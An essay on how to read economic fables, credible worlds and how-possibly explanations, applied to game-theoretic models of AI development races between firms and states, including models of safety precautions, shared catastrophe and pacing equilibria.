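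A counterexample can't refute a case as it can a rule, because cases don't contradict each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A model in which players care only about money implies that the first player will offer almost nothing and the second will accept. If an experiment turned out differently, someone who took the model as a rule would have to revise it. Gilboa and colleagues would keep both the model and the experiment as cases, and ask which of them a new situation resembles more.

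The same approach would let a reader keep both the 2013 model and the game in which Roussel and colleagues found that a moratorium can serve each state's interest. The reader would then ask how well real developers know their own position, whether they can respond to each other, and how much their precautions delay them. But Gilboa and colleagues offer no formula for similarity. They leave that judgement to whoever uses the model, and two sensible people can disagree. They also say they are describing how economists work, not claiming that it is the best way.

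A later paper by the same four (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018, in *Economics*) describes a use that depends less on similarity. Suppose a government calculates the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the tax rate by current sales. An economist can object that people will probably buy less once the tax raises the price. She has found a flaw in the argument even if she can't say what the revenue will be.

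The paper generalizes this into a distinction between prediction and criticism. A theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows under every acceptable way of modelling the situation. The same theory can be used to criticize an argument if the argument fails under at least one of those models, so criticism is much easier than prediction.

Race models are well suited to finding missing premises in arguments about AI safety. In the 2013 model, a disaster hurts every team, including the winner, but two teams can still end up with a 25 percent risk of one. So the argument that developers will be careful enough because a disaster would hurt the winner too needs another premise, perhaps that precautions don't slow developers down or that developers can trust each other to take them. The model can show this without being an accurate picture of AI development. But it doesn't show that developers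 will be careless, since the argument's conclusion could still be true even though its reasoning is incomplete.

### A fable for every moral

The main objection to reading models as fables is that a clever author can write one for any moral. Rubinstein showed how easily this can be done when he and Michele Piccione built a model of a "jungle", where nobody owns anything and the strong can take what they want from the weak. They made it as similar as possible to the standard model of a market and proved similar theorems about it. For example, they proved that an equilibrium exists and that, under some technical conditions, it is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Economics students learn the same result about markets, where it can sound like praise. Rubinstein calls the jungle a rhetorical exercise, meant to make those students doubt what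 they have learned.

Race models can support opposite conclusions in the same way. At high enmity, the 2013 model can favour secrecy, while the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues favours openness if luck plays a large enough role. A reader who wanted to argue for secrecy or for openness could choose the model that supports it.

The best reply is that anyone who builds a formal model has to list the assumptions that lead to its moral. *Economic Fables* makes this point in favour of mathematics, which requires a writer who says "therefore" to supply a proof. When two models have opposite morals, readers can compare them line by line to find which assumption makes the difference, which they couldn't do with two of Aesop's fables. The jungle model, for example, differs from the market model because power replaces ownership. In the dispute over openness, much depends on whether the strongest competitor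 always wins, so readers can ask how much luck matters in AI development.

I think this reply succeeds as a defence of writing fables, but not of believing their morals.

The question about luck can be answered only by studying AI developers, and until someone answers it, neither model gives a reason to prefer secrecy or openness. Robert Sugden, in his account of credible worlds, and Cartwright, in her work on capacities, try to explain when a model could support stronger conclusions.

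### Hard science or storytelling

Ingrao objects to how economists behave when they hold the fable view. She argues that they owe much of their scientific prestige to mathematics, but when critics point out that their assumptions are false, they reply that the models are only stories or thought experiments. She calls it an "honest disclaimer" when a theorist admits that a model can't settle questions of policy. She credits Rubinstein with keeping to it, but says many others make the disclaimer and then give advice anyway. One of her examples is Edward Prescott's Nobel lecture in 2004, three years before the global financial crisis began, in which he suggested that a paper he had written with Finn Kydland might have helped to make the economy more stable.

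She is not satisfied with the honest version either. She asks why mathematics should be the test of good economics if models don't help economists give better advice. She also asks who has trained readers to judge for themselves how similar a model is to the world, as Gilboa and colleagues propose they should. She wants economists to make more use of history and careful argument in prose, including to check whether a model's story is believable.

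Political scientists, who also build models of arms races, have a similar gap between how they justify their models and how they use them. In *Models-As-Fables*, Johnson argues that they usually justify models as a way to generate predictions that researchers can test against evidence, but don't actually use them that way. He proposes that the models are better understood as fables.

Ingrao writes mostly about macroeconomics, but her complaint also applies to Armstrong and colleagues' advice to build trust and merge research groups. If a critic objects that real laboratories don't set their safety level once and for all, a defender can answer that the model is only a simple illustration. That is fair, though it also weakens the recommendation. A simple illustration can be a good reason to study whether trust makes developers more careful, but recommending trust over the alternatives would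 require the kind of evidence Ingrao asks for, such as a history of what rival developers did when they trusted each other and when they didn't.

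## Reading the model as a credible world

Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, thinks we can learn something true about the world from the best economic models, even though their assumptions are false and they make no testable predictions. He has no sympathy with theorists who admit in private that they are only playing a game with other theorists. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) examined two models that many economists admire, to find out how we can learn from them.

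### A market with no sales and a city on a checkerboard

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars starts from the large gap in price between a new car and one that has just left the showroom. He imagines a market where a car's quality is measured by what it is worth to its owner, and qualities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But only owners know their own car's quality, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

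Suppose the values that owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from zero to $20,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does but can't tell good cars from bad. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at no more than three quarters of the price, so no car is ever sold. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth $10,000 to an owner and $15,000 to a buyer, and they could trade at any price in between.

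Used cars do sell in practice, so Sugden takes Akerlof to be exaggerating a real tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones. But Akerlof gave no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do.

Sugden's other example comes from a 1978 book by Thomas Schelling, who asked readers to scatter dimes and pennies over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some empty. The coins stand for two groups of people. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. This leaves its old neighbours of the same kind with one fewer coin like themselves, so some of them may become discontented and move too. Sugden tried this on a computer and confirmed that the coins end up sharply segregated, although a coin can be content when most of its neighbours are of the other kind.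 Sugden thinks Schelling was trying to explain real cities as well as to refute the idea that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice, though some readers value the model only for the refutation.

### From the model to the world

Schelling's model shows that segregation emerges if people live on a checkerboard and come in two colours, and if all the model's other assumptions hold. With every condition included, this is a theorem, and nothing about a real city like Philadelphia follows from it. Schelling wanted readers to believe a much more general claim about cities, which they can't deduce from the model.

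Sugden argues that modellers get from a model to the real world by induction, which means reasoning from particular cases to a wider class. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden suggests that an imaginary city can be one of the cases too. In Sugden's view, Schelling constructed a new city rather than stripping the details from a real one. The more easily we can believe that this city could have existed, Sugden argues, the more confident we can be in reasoning from it to real cities.

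Akerlof and Schelling could point to real effects, such as cheap nearly new cars and segregated cities, that resembled those in their models. Sugden (2012) sums up the inference in *How fictional accounts can explain*: "from the similarity of effects we infer a similarity of causes". No AI race has yet ended in the kind of disaster the models describe, so readers have to reason in the other direction, first establishing that the causes in the model are at work among real developers and then inferring that the effect may follow. Sugden allows this inference too, but it makes the model's assumptions matter more.

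### What makes a world credible

Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel. A novelist can name her hero Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, even if the plot requires only a middle-aged Englishman. Readers accept these details because such a man could exist. They would object if she named him Duck Bill Platypus, or if he did something out of character.

A credible world has to be more than logically consistent. Sugden (2023) repeated this point in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* after Gilboa and his co-authors described his view as focusing on logical coherence. The assumptions must fit together naturally. If people are brilliant calculators in one part of a model and follow crude rules of thumb in another, readers may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result. The assumptions must also fit what we know about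 how causes work in the real world, though they needn't describe any actual situation.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues passes some of these tests. Setting enmity at exactly 0.5 is no worse than making Frank 48. It is odder that teams with no idea of their own capability know exactly how much each precaution will slow them down. The two teams also knowingly build an AI with a 99.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would be out of character for almost any real developer. Rubinstein could set that result aside and keep the fable. For Sugden's purposes, the model is a credible world only for some values of its parameters.

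### Isolating a cause

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks we learn about the world from models because they isolate causes, much as experiments do. A modeller isolates a cause by assuming other influences are absent, instead of keeping them out of a laboratory as an experimenter would. For example, an astronomer can study the pull between the Sun and one planet by assuming that the other planets exert no force. This assumption is false, but its purpose is to isolate a real cause.

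Sugden objected that nobody could turn a real city such as Norwich into a checkerboard by removing things from it. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, replied that a finished model achieves isolation however the modeller built it. Just as chemists sometimes purify a substance by adding something to it, modellers can give people perfect information, seemingly a superhuman power, to remove the search for information from the model. Mäki concluded that modellers construct and isolate at the same time, and that his view is compatible with Sugden's.

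Sugden did not object to a modeller claiming to have isolated a mechanism that operates in the real world. But he thought this only restates the claim that the model explains something, without giving a reason to believe it.

Mäki's view helps readers see what a defender of a race model has to show. The teams in the 2013 model can't negotiate, so the model isolates rivalry from diplomacy. Leaving diplomacy out is harmless if it would only weaken the pressure rivalry creates anyway. But if the possibility of a deal changes how rivals behave from the start, the model has removed part of the cause it was meant to study.

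### Cartwright's objection

Nancy Cartwright's objection relies on her concept of a capacity. A cause has a capacity if it makes the same contribution in many different settings, even when other causes hide the result. The Sun has a capacity to attract planets, so an astronomer can calculate its pull alone and then add the pull of other bodies. She argues that readers can apply a model's result to the world only if the cause has a stable capacity, and that evidence for this has to come from outside the model.

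Cartwright also thinks economists face a special difficulty because they have few well-established laws like those physicists use to work out what an isolated cause will do. Economists have to add assumptions about the structure of the situation, and their results often depend on these. When a reader can see that the real situation differs in ways that matter to the result, she considers the inductive leap a bad bet.

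Her objection is serious for the 2013 model, where learning about rivals makes the race safer for some values of µ and more dangerous for others. If the effect of this information isn't stable even within one model, readers have no stable result to apply to the real world. The result about enmity holds up better, because reducing enmity never raises the risk in any version of the game. But readers would still need evidence about real rivals to know whether this is also true outside the game.

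Cartwright had pointed to a variant of Schelling's model in which the amount of segregation depends on the shape of the city. Sugden replied in 2009 that the people in that variant always prefer more integration, a completely different assumption from Schelling's, so the variant doesn't count against him. On the wider issue, in a passage he quoted again in 2012, he said he wanted to describe how economists actually reason and ask whether it helps them understand the economy, not to give philosophers a principle that would justify induction. He added that everyone relies on induction in daily life, so it shouldn't be surprising that scientists do too.

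This is a reasonable defence of induction in general, but readers can't use it to decide which inductions to trust. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, point out that a checkerboard differs from a city in many ways. In a city, for example, people live on top of each other. They argue that resemblance makes a model credible only once we have reason to think the differences don't affect the result.

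### Is credibility only a feeling?

Some critics suspect that a credible model is just one that feels right to economists. In *The explanation paradox*, the philosopher Julian Reiss (2012) pointed out that three popular beliefs contradict each other: economic models are false, they explain things anyway, and only true accounts can explain. He didn't think that treating models as credible worlds resolved the contradiction, partly because what people find credible depends on their upbringing and training.

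Northcott and Alexandrova (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, deny that economic models explain anything and argue that we should distrust the intuition that they do. Rosenberg (2025), in *Solving the explanation paradox*, traces this intuition to human evolution. He argues that early humans needed to explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and that we still find such explanations convincing where they work poorly. If he is right, readers of race models should be especially careful, because a story about rivals who want a prize and fear each other is the kind of explanation we would find convincing.

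Sugden accepts that judgements of similarity are partly subjective. An economist who believes people usually choose rationally will find a model of rational players more lifelike than a colleague who believes they rely on rules of thumb would. Sugden denies that credibility is enough to make a model explanatory, and he thinks a research community earns its authority by discovering unexpected regularities that turn out to be predictable. Modellers of AI races have no such record yet, so by Sugden's standard their sense of what is credible has little authority.

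Mäki distinguishes several meanings of "credible". A mechanism is conceivable if it fits our general beliefs about people and society. It is plausible if we think it is probably operating in the case at hand, which requires evidence specific to that case. A model can also be persuasive, which depends partly on the audience and the modeller's skill. The mechanisms in race models are clearly conceivable, and policymakers often find the models persuasive. Whether the mechanisms are plausible depends on how closely competition in AI resembles the race in the models.

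### A finish line

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest with the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition between the United States and China isn't a race. They are law professors who want to defend AI regulation, so the paper is advocacy, but readers can check its specific reasons against the models.

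The space race had a clear finish line, which was reached when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. A patent race ends when the winner gets a legal right to exclude the others. AI development has no such clear finish line, because each system is followed by another. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could permanently win a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

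An AI that could improve itself might create something like a finish line, because a small lead could then grow. Much depends on how capability grows. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. If capability doubles every month, the leader always has 16 times as much as the rival. If it grows by one unit a month from zero, the leader has 12 units to the rival's 8 after a year, but 60 to 56 after five years, when the lead hardly matters. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with limits set by hardware and electricity, where they think China may have advantages. But they also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. If those included the power to stop everyone else, the race would have a finish line.

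### A prize that goes mostly to the first

According to the Action Plan, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has also warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind everywhere.

Recent experience suggests that leads in AI don't last long. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson also report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using these exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Customers can switch easily between AI products, and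 the leading companies often change places in the rankings.

Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines are exceptions. They have lasted for decades because they depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. A country might keep a lead in AI hardware in the same way. Arbel and Tokson admit that there are good arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find lasting advantages.

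Sharing the prize greatly reduces the risk of disaster in the 2013 model. If the teams care only about money, enmity measures how much less a loser gets than the winner. With two uninformed teams and a µ of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 75 percent when a loser gets 40 percent of what the winner gets, and 25 percent when it gets 80 percent. So if rivals can copy the leader quickly, the pressure to cut precautions may be much weaker than in a winner-takes-all race. But copying also spreads dangerous capabilities to more people. The model leaves out this danger because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in it.

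### Safety that costs speed

Some powerful people believe that safety slows AI development. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused to work on safety, it could end up dependent on Chinese AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if every competitor joined, which suggests he thinks that stopping alone would put his company at a disadvantage.

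Arbel and Tokson agree that racing makes companies less cautious, and they list weak cybersecurity at AI companies as one result. But they also describe incentives to be careful. Customers want reliable products, so a company that skipped its tests might gain a few weeks and then lose their business. Companies that fear lawsuits also have a reason to test their systems properly.

None of this evidence measures how much a precaution slows development. Technology lobbyists who blame regulation for slowing the industry have an interest in making the slowdown sound large. For part of the model, though, developers' beliefs about the slowdown may matter more than its actual size. A laboratory that wrongly thinks it will lose the lead by testing may still cut its tests, and its system will be just as dangerous as if it had been right.

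### What rivals know about each other

Companies learn a lot about each other from released products, public rankings, research papers and employees who change jobs. They know less about unreleased systems and about how their rivals built the released ones. Governments can keep military projects secret, though Arbel and Tokson expect spying in a true race between the United States and China. They mention at least one known theft of data from a major AI company and suggest that others may have gone unnoticed.

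So real rivals are somewhere between the private and public versions of the 2013 model. A bigger problem is that neither version lets a team become more capable by learning its rival's capability. In the real world, news of a leader's progress can help a laggard narrow the gap. The release of o1, for example, showed DeepSeek and others that reasoning models could work at scale, so they knew where to direct their own research.

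### Firms and states

The four assumptions are not equally credible, and some suit companies better than governments. My judgements, on the evidence so far, are these:

| Assumption | AI companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| There is a finish line | Not credible, since companies keep competing after every release | Credible only if one system could let a state stop its rivals for good |
| The first gets most of the prize | Doubtful, since rivals have copied major advances within months | Doubtful as a fact, but credible as a belief of US officials |
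| Safety costs speed | Credible for tests that delay a release, though nobody knows how much | Credible as a belief of US officials, though nobody knows how much |
| Rivals know each other's progress | Credible for released products | Doubtful for secret military projects |

For companies, a more credible world would be a long contest in which leads are short and often change hands. We could still infer from it that a company afraid of falling behind may skip a test that would delay a release, but not that the next release will decide the whole contest.

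States could behave like the players in a race model even without a finish line or much of a prize. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may help create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. But the officials they quote are all American. To find the two-player game credible as a model of the United States and China, readers would also need evidence that Chinese leaders see the contest the same way.

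## Reading the model as a how-possibly explanation

Readers who doubt that real AI companies are much like the players in a race model can still make a weaker claim than Sugden's, that the model shows one way an outcome could come about. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, as distinct from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what did bring the outcome about.

### Dray's ladder

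The idea of a how-possibly explanation comes from William Dray, a philosopher of history. He argued in 1957 that people who ask for an explanation often want to know how an event could have happened at all. Many philosophers at the time thought that explaining an event meant showing that it was to be expected, given general laws and the circumstances. Dray imagined a radio broadcast of a baseball game in which the announcer says that a ball is about to hit high up on the fence, and then that a fielder has caught it. Listeners wonder how anyone could catch a ball so far off the ground until they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. They couldn't have predicted the catch from the ladder, but they no longer have a reason to think it was impossible.

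In Dray's example of a how-possibly explanation, the fielder climbed a real ladder. Philosophers of economics later applied the term to models in which the factor that explains the outcome may also be imaginary.

### What "possible" means

Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2020), in *How-Possibly Explanations in Economics: Anything Goes?*, argue that not every how-possibly explanation is acceptable, because each one is a claim that can be true or false. A how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that A happens because of B", whereas a how-actually explanation has the form "A happened because of B". The how-possibly claim is false if B couldn't bring about A. Since almost anything is possible in some sense, anyone who makes such a claim also has to specify the kind of possibility.

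Epistemic possibility depends on what we know. Suppose a laboratory shortens its safety tests soon after a rival announces strong results. For all an outsider knows, the rival's results were the reason. If a memo later shows that the laboratory decided this a month before it heard of the results, that explanation is no longer epistemically possible.

Objective possibility depends on what the relevant causes can do, regardless of what anyone knows. Even after the memo turns up, it is still objectively possible for a laboratory to shorten its tests because a rival is close. Conversely, an engineer who hasn't finished her calculations may be unable to rule out a bridge design that could never stand.

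Paul Krugman's 1979 model of trade illustrates the difference. In older theories, countries trade because they differ, for instance because one has better land and another cheaper labour. Krugman imagined countries with the same technology and tastes. Each product has a fixed start-up cost, so each unit gets cheaper as a firm makes more, and consumers like variety. Firms in each country therefore specialize in different products, and the countries trade even though neither has a natural advantage in anything.

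No two real countries are as alike as those in the model, and nobody needs to believe they are. The model supports an objective claim, that economies of scale can cause trade without any such difference between countries. The claim that economies of scale may be the reason France and Germany sell each other cars is epistemic, and to assess it we would have to know something about French and German car factories.

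The political scientist Robert Axelrod and two colleagues got a comparable result by simulating players who repeatedly faced a prisoner's dilemma. Earlier simulations had placed the players on a grid, so that cooperators could gather in one neighbourhood. Axelrod's team linked the players at random instead, but let them keep the same partners from round to round, and cooperation still survived. So lasting partnerships can support cooperation without neighbourhoods. If we find a real market where traders cooperate but change partners every day, lasting partnerships aren't the reason there, but the objective claim that they can support cooperation is still true.

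Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien think their distinctions can help make sense of disputes about method, and some disputes about race models are of this kind. If a modeller says that competition can weaken precautions, and a critic replies that a particular company has strict lawyers, both may be right.

### Beliefs about what can't happen

It isn't obvious what anyone learns from a model that shows only that something is possible. In 2009, Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed an answer for what he calls minimal models, which don't resemble any part of the real world or rely on accepted regularities. He thinks people learn from a model if working through it changes how confident they are in some hypothesis about the world. A minimal model can do this when the hypothesis is that something is impossible or necessary. For example, someone who believes that sharp segregation always requires strong prejudice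 should be less sure of it after watching Schelling's coins separate.

What people learn in this way depends on what they believed before. Someone who always thought that mild preferences could segregate a city has no belief for the model to refute. So when we say that a race model demonstrates a possibility, we also have to ask who thought the outcome was impossible.

Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, distinguishes five types of learning from how-possibly explanations. He also points out that a model's processes, background conditions and results may all be merely possible. This matters for AI races because some models offer a possible process behind behaviour we already see, while others describe an outcome that has never happened, such as a lasting slowdown that rival companies enforce on each other.

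*No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) rejects the whole approach. It argues that the approach's defenders haven't identified which features of a minimal model are supposed to teach us anything, and that we can't learn about the real world from such a model unless we add information or assumptions about that world.

This seems right when the belief is about causes. Schelling's coins move because he gave them a rule, so readers can conclude something about families only if they assume that families sometimes move because of who their neighbours are. This assumption is weak, because readers don't have to know how often it happens or how much it contributes to segregation in any city.

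When the belief is about logic, readers may not need to add anything. For example, someone might claim that rational rivals always race, however dangerous racing is. A single consistent game in which they don't refutes this, even if the game is nothing like the AI industry.

### A menu of explanations

Researchers keep building variants of Schelling's model long after everyone has accepted his point, even though a belief that something is impossible needs to be refuted only once. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat (2014) suggested that this is because researchers learn from whole families of models, while philosophers pay too much attention to single ones. Each new model can add to a menu of possible explanations, or show what would happen if one of the conditions were different. Someone studying a real city can then use evidence to rule explanations out, and is less likely to settle for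 the first one that fits if the menu is longer.

The possible explanations of how competition affects AI releases include mechanisms with opposite effects. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find two ways competition can distort the timing of releases. If moving first is an advantage, firms may release their systems too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back because they can learn from a rival's experiment without running their own, and then too few enter the market.

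*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete for a prize through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) with two other economists, and in that model a larger number of firms makes the race more dangerous. The two models are compatible as how-possibly explanations, which show only how an outcome could arise, though at least one would have to be wrong if both were forecasts about the AI industry.

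A list of possible explanations doesn't show how likely each one is, though. More economists have modelled premature release than free-riding, but they may just find it more interesting, so this isn't a reason to think it is more common.

### Do possible explanations explain anything?

Northcott and Alexandrova argue that economic models don't explain anything. They think an explanation has to identify the real causes of an event, so a possible explanation doesn't count as one. They accept that models can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. In a later essay, they discussed the informal truces between enemy trenches in the First World War, which Axelrod had analysed as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They argued that historians' detailed accounts explain the truces and that the game adds little.

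The how-possibly view also offers a way out of Reiss's paradox about how false models can explain anything, because a false description of the actual world can support a true claim about what is possible. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues is false of every real laboratory, but it may still be true that a narrow lead could cause a developer to cut its precautions, and the model can help show this.

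Defenders of how-possibly explanations who give this reply concede that the model doesn't explain any actual event by itself, which is most of what Northcott and Alexandrova wanted to prove.

In *How Could Models in Economics Possibly Provide ‘How-Actually’ Explanations?*, Çevik (2025) thinks they concede too much. His first example is the fall in personal computer prices in the 1980s. When IBM launched its first PC in 1981, it had little competition and could charge around $7,000. Then companies such as Compaq and Dell began making similar machines, and prices fell. Economists explain this with the textbook model of a perfectly competitive market, in which new firms increase supply and push down the price. The PC market was never perfectly competitive, but Çevik argues that the model still correctly explains why IBM couldn't keep its high profits once the others arrived.

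His second example, also by Krugman, is the 1991 core-periphery model, in which firms can locate in either of two identical regions. Firms gain from being near customers and workers, but they also want to avoid competitors. When transport is cheap and economies of scale are large, industry gathers in one region. Critics complain that the model can't explain why industry gathered in one place and not another. Çevik replies that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The model may explain why industry clustered rather than spread out, even if it can't explain why it clustered in a particular region. Researchers choose the question according to their interests, but whether the model answers it is an objective matter.

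Çevik is right that a false model can contribute to a how-actually explanation, but the explanation also needs evidence from outside the model. In the computer example, we know from such evidence that new firms entered and that prices fell afterwards. That isn't enough, because computer chips were also getting cheaper. Anyone who credits the new firms has to show that cheaper chips don't account for the whole fall in prices.

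Çevik separates whether a model's "if... then" statement is true from whether the "if" part holds in a particular case. For race models, economists have made far more progress on the first question than on the second. So for now it makes more sense to assess these models as how-possibly explanations, and two from 2026 are good candidates.

### Racing when winning isn't worth it

In the first of these models, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed gives a firm a better chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

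In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, disaster is so likely that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda, a co-author, told her university's policy school that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate" (UChicago Harris 2026).

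A simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI safely gains 10 and the others gain nothing, but in a disaster every firm loses 90, including any that stayed out of the race. The risk of disaster is 9 percent if three firms race and 11 percent if four do.

With three firms, AGI is worth 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 90 = 1 to the firm that builds it. With four, it is worth 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1, so the race has passed the critical size. But each firm still does better by staying than by leaving. If it stays, it has a one in four chance of being first, so it expects 0.25 × 8.9 − 9.9, or about −7.7. If it leaves, the other three carry on, and it expects −0.09 × 90 = −8.1. Leaving reduces its expected harm by 1.8 but reduces its expected winnings by 2.2. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0.

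This works only because one firm's departure doesn't reduce the risk by much. If the fourth firm raised the risk from 9 to 12 percent, its expected payoff from staying would be about −8.6, and it would leave.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* had already described the basic mechanism before the 2026 paper: if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first, a player gains no protection by waiting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add an explanation of how market structure can bring firms to this point. They also find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. This contradicts the common assumption that more resources must make a race more dangerous.

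The model also refutes a more important belief, that self-interested firms would never race to build something they expect to make them worse off. People usually rely on this belief without stating it. They do so when they conclude that AI executives can't mean their warnings about catastrophe because they are still building AI, or when they expect companies to stop voluntarily once the technology becomes too dangerous for them.

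The model supports the objective possibility of such a race, since a private prize and a shared disaster can together keep firms racing when none of them would want to win in isolation. It is also epistemically possible that some AI companies are in this position now, because nothing we know rules it out.

But executives who warn about AI and build it anyway might have other reasons. They might think that disaster is a serious risk but still unlikely enough for AGI to be worth having, or that their own company would build it more safely than its rivals. In either case they would see being first as good, and the model's most surprising result wouldn't apply to them. To find out which explanation is correct, we would need to know how much they value winning, which we can't tell from their public warnings.

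### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", by which he meant slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In a statement dated July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

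Another objection is that if one company slows down, its rivals will press ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this objection to the investors Marc Andreessen and Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Fudenberg and Koh then ask whether firms that care only about their own profits could slow to a safe pace without government help.

In their game, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe so far, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. If either firm goes above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

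A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r, so it values them less the later they come.

### Why both firms do better by pacing

Suppose the two firms have equal capabilities and are exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and safety keeps up with them. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β), without any danger. For each unit of current profit, the whole stream of future profits is worth

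1/[r − g(α − β)].

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. To allow for a danger that changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ, as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is with the real, changing danger. Racing is then worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is better for both firms if λ, the danger they avoid, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that each firm gives up when they both pace.

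In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms are therefore about 16 percent better off if they pace. If λ were 0.5, they would do equally well either way.

### Why they might race anyway

We can't predict from this comparison what the firms will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players also prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, but neither sticks to it. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by breaking away on its own.

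In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If one firm breaks away from the threshold, the other follows at once, so the first never gets a useful lead. If it keeps going, it gets the 0.345 from a joint race instead of the 0.40 from pacing. The firms hold each other to a safe pace this way, but only because they can see each other's progress and respond quickly, which players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't do.

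When λ is below 0.5, this threat is useless. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, and that payoff is now higher than the one from pacing. So the lower cutoff for equilibrium is (1 − g)(α − β), the value at which the firms are equally well off pacing or racing.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows down to the speed of safety, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. Each firm loses less when both slow down, because its rival also becomes less of a threat. So a hazard can be high enough to make joint pacing better than joint racing but too low to make slowing down alone worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh give the case of a firm with a small lead, which gets 0.3396 if it paces until its racing rival catches up and then races, but 0.3448 if it races from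 the start.

With the other numbers unchanged, three levels of hazard give three different results:

| Effective hazard (λ) | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Pacing and racing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

In the last row, racing is so dangerous that a firm on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The firms are safest when the technology is most dangerous, because the threat to their own profits makes them careful.

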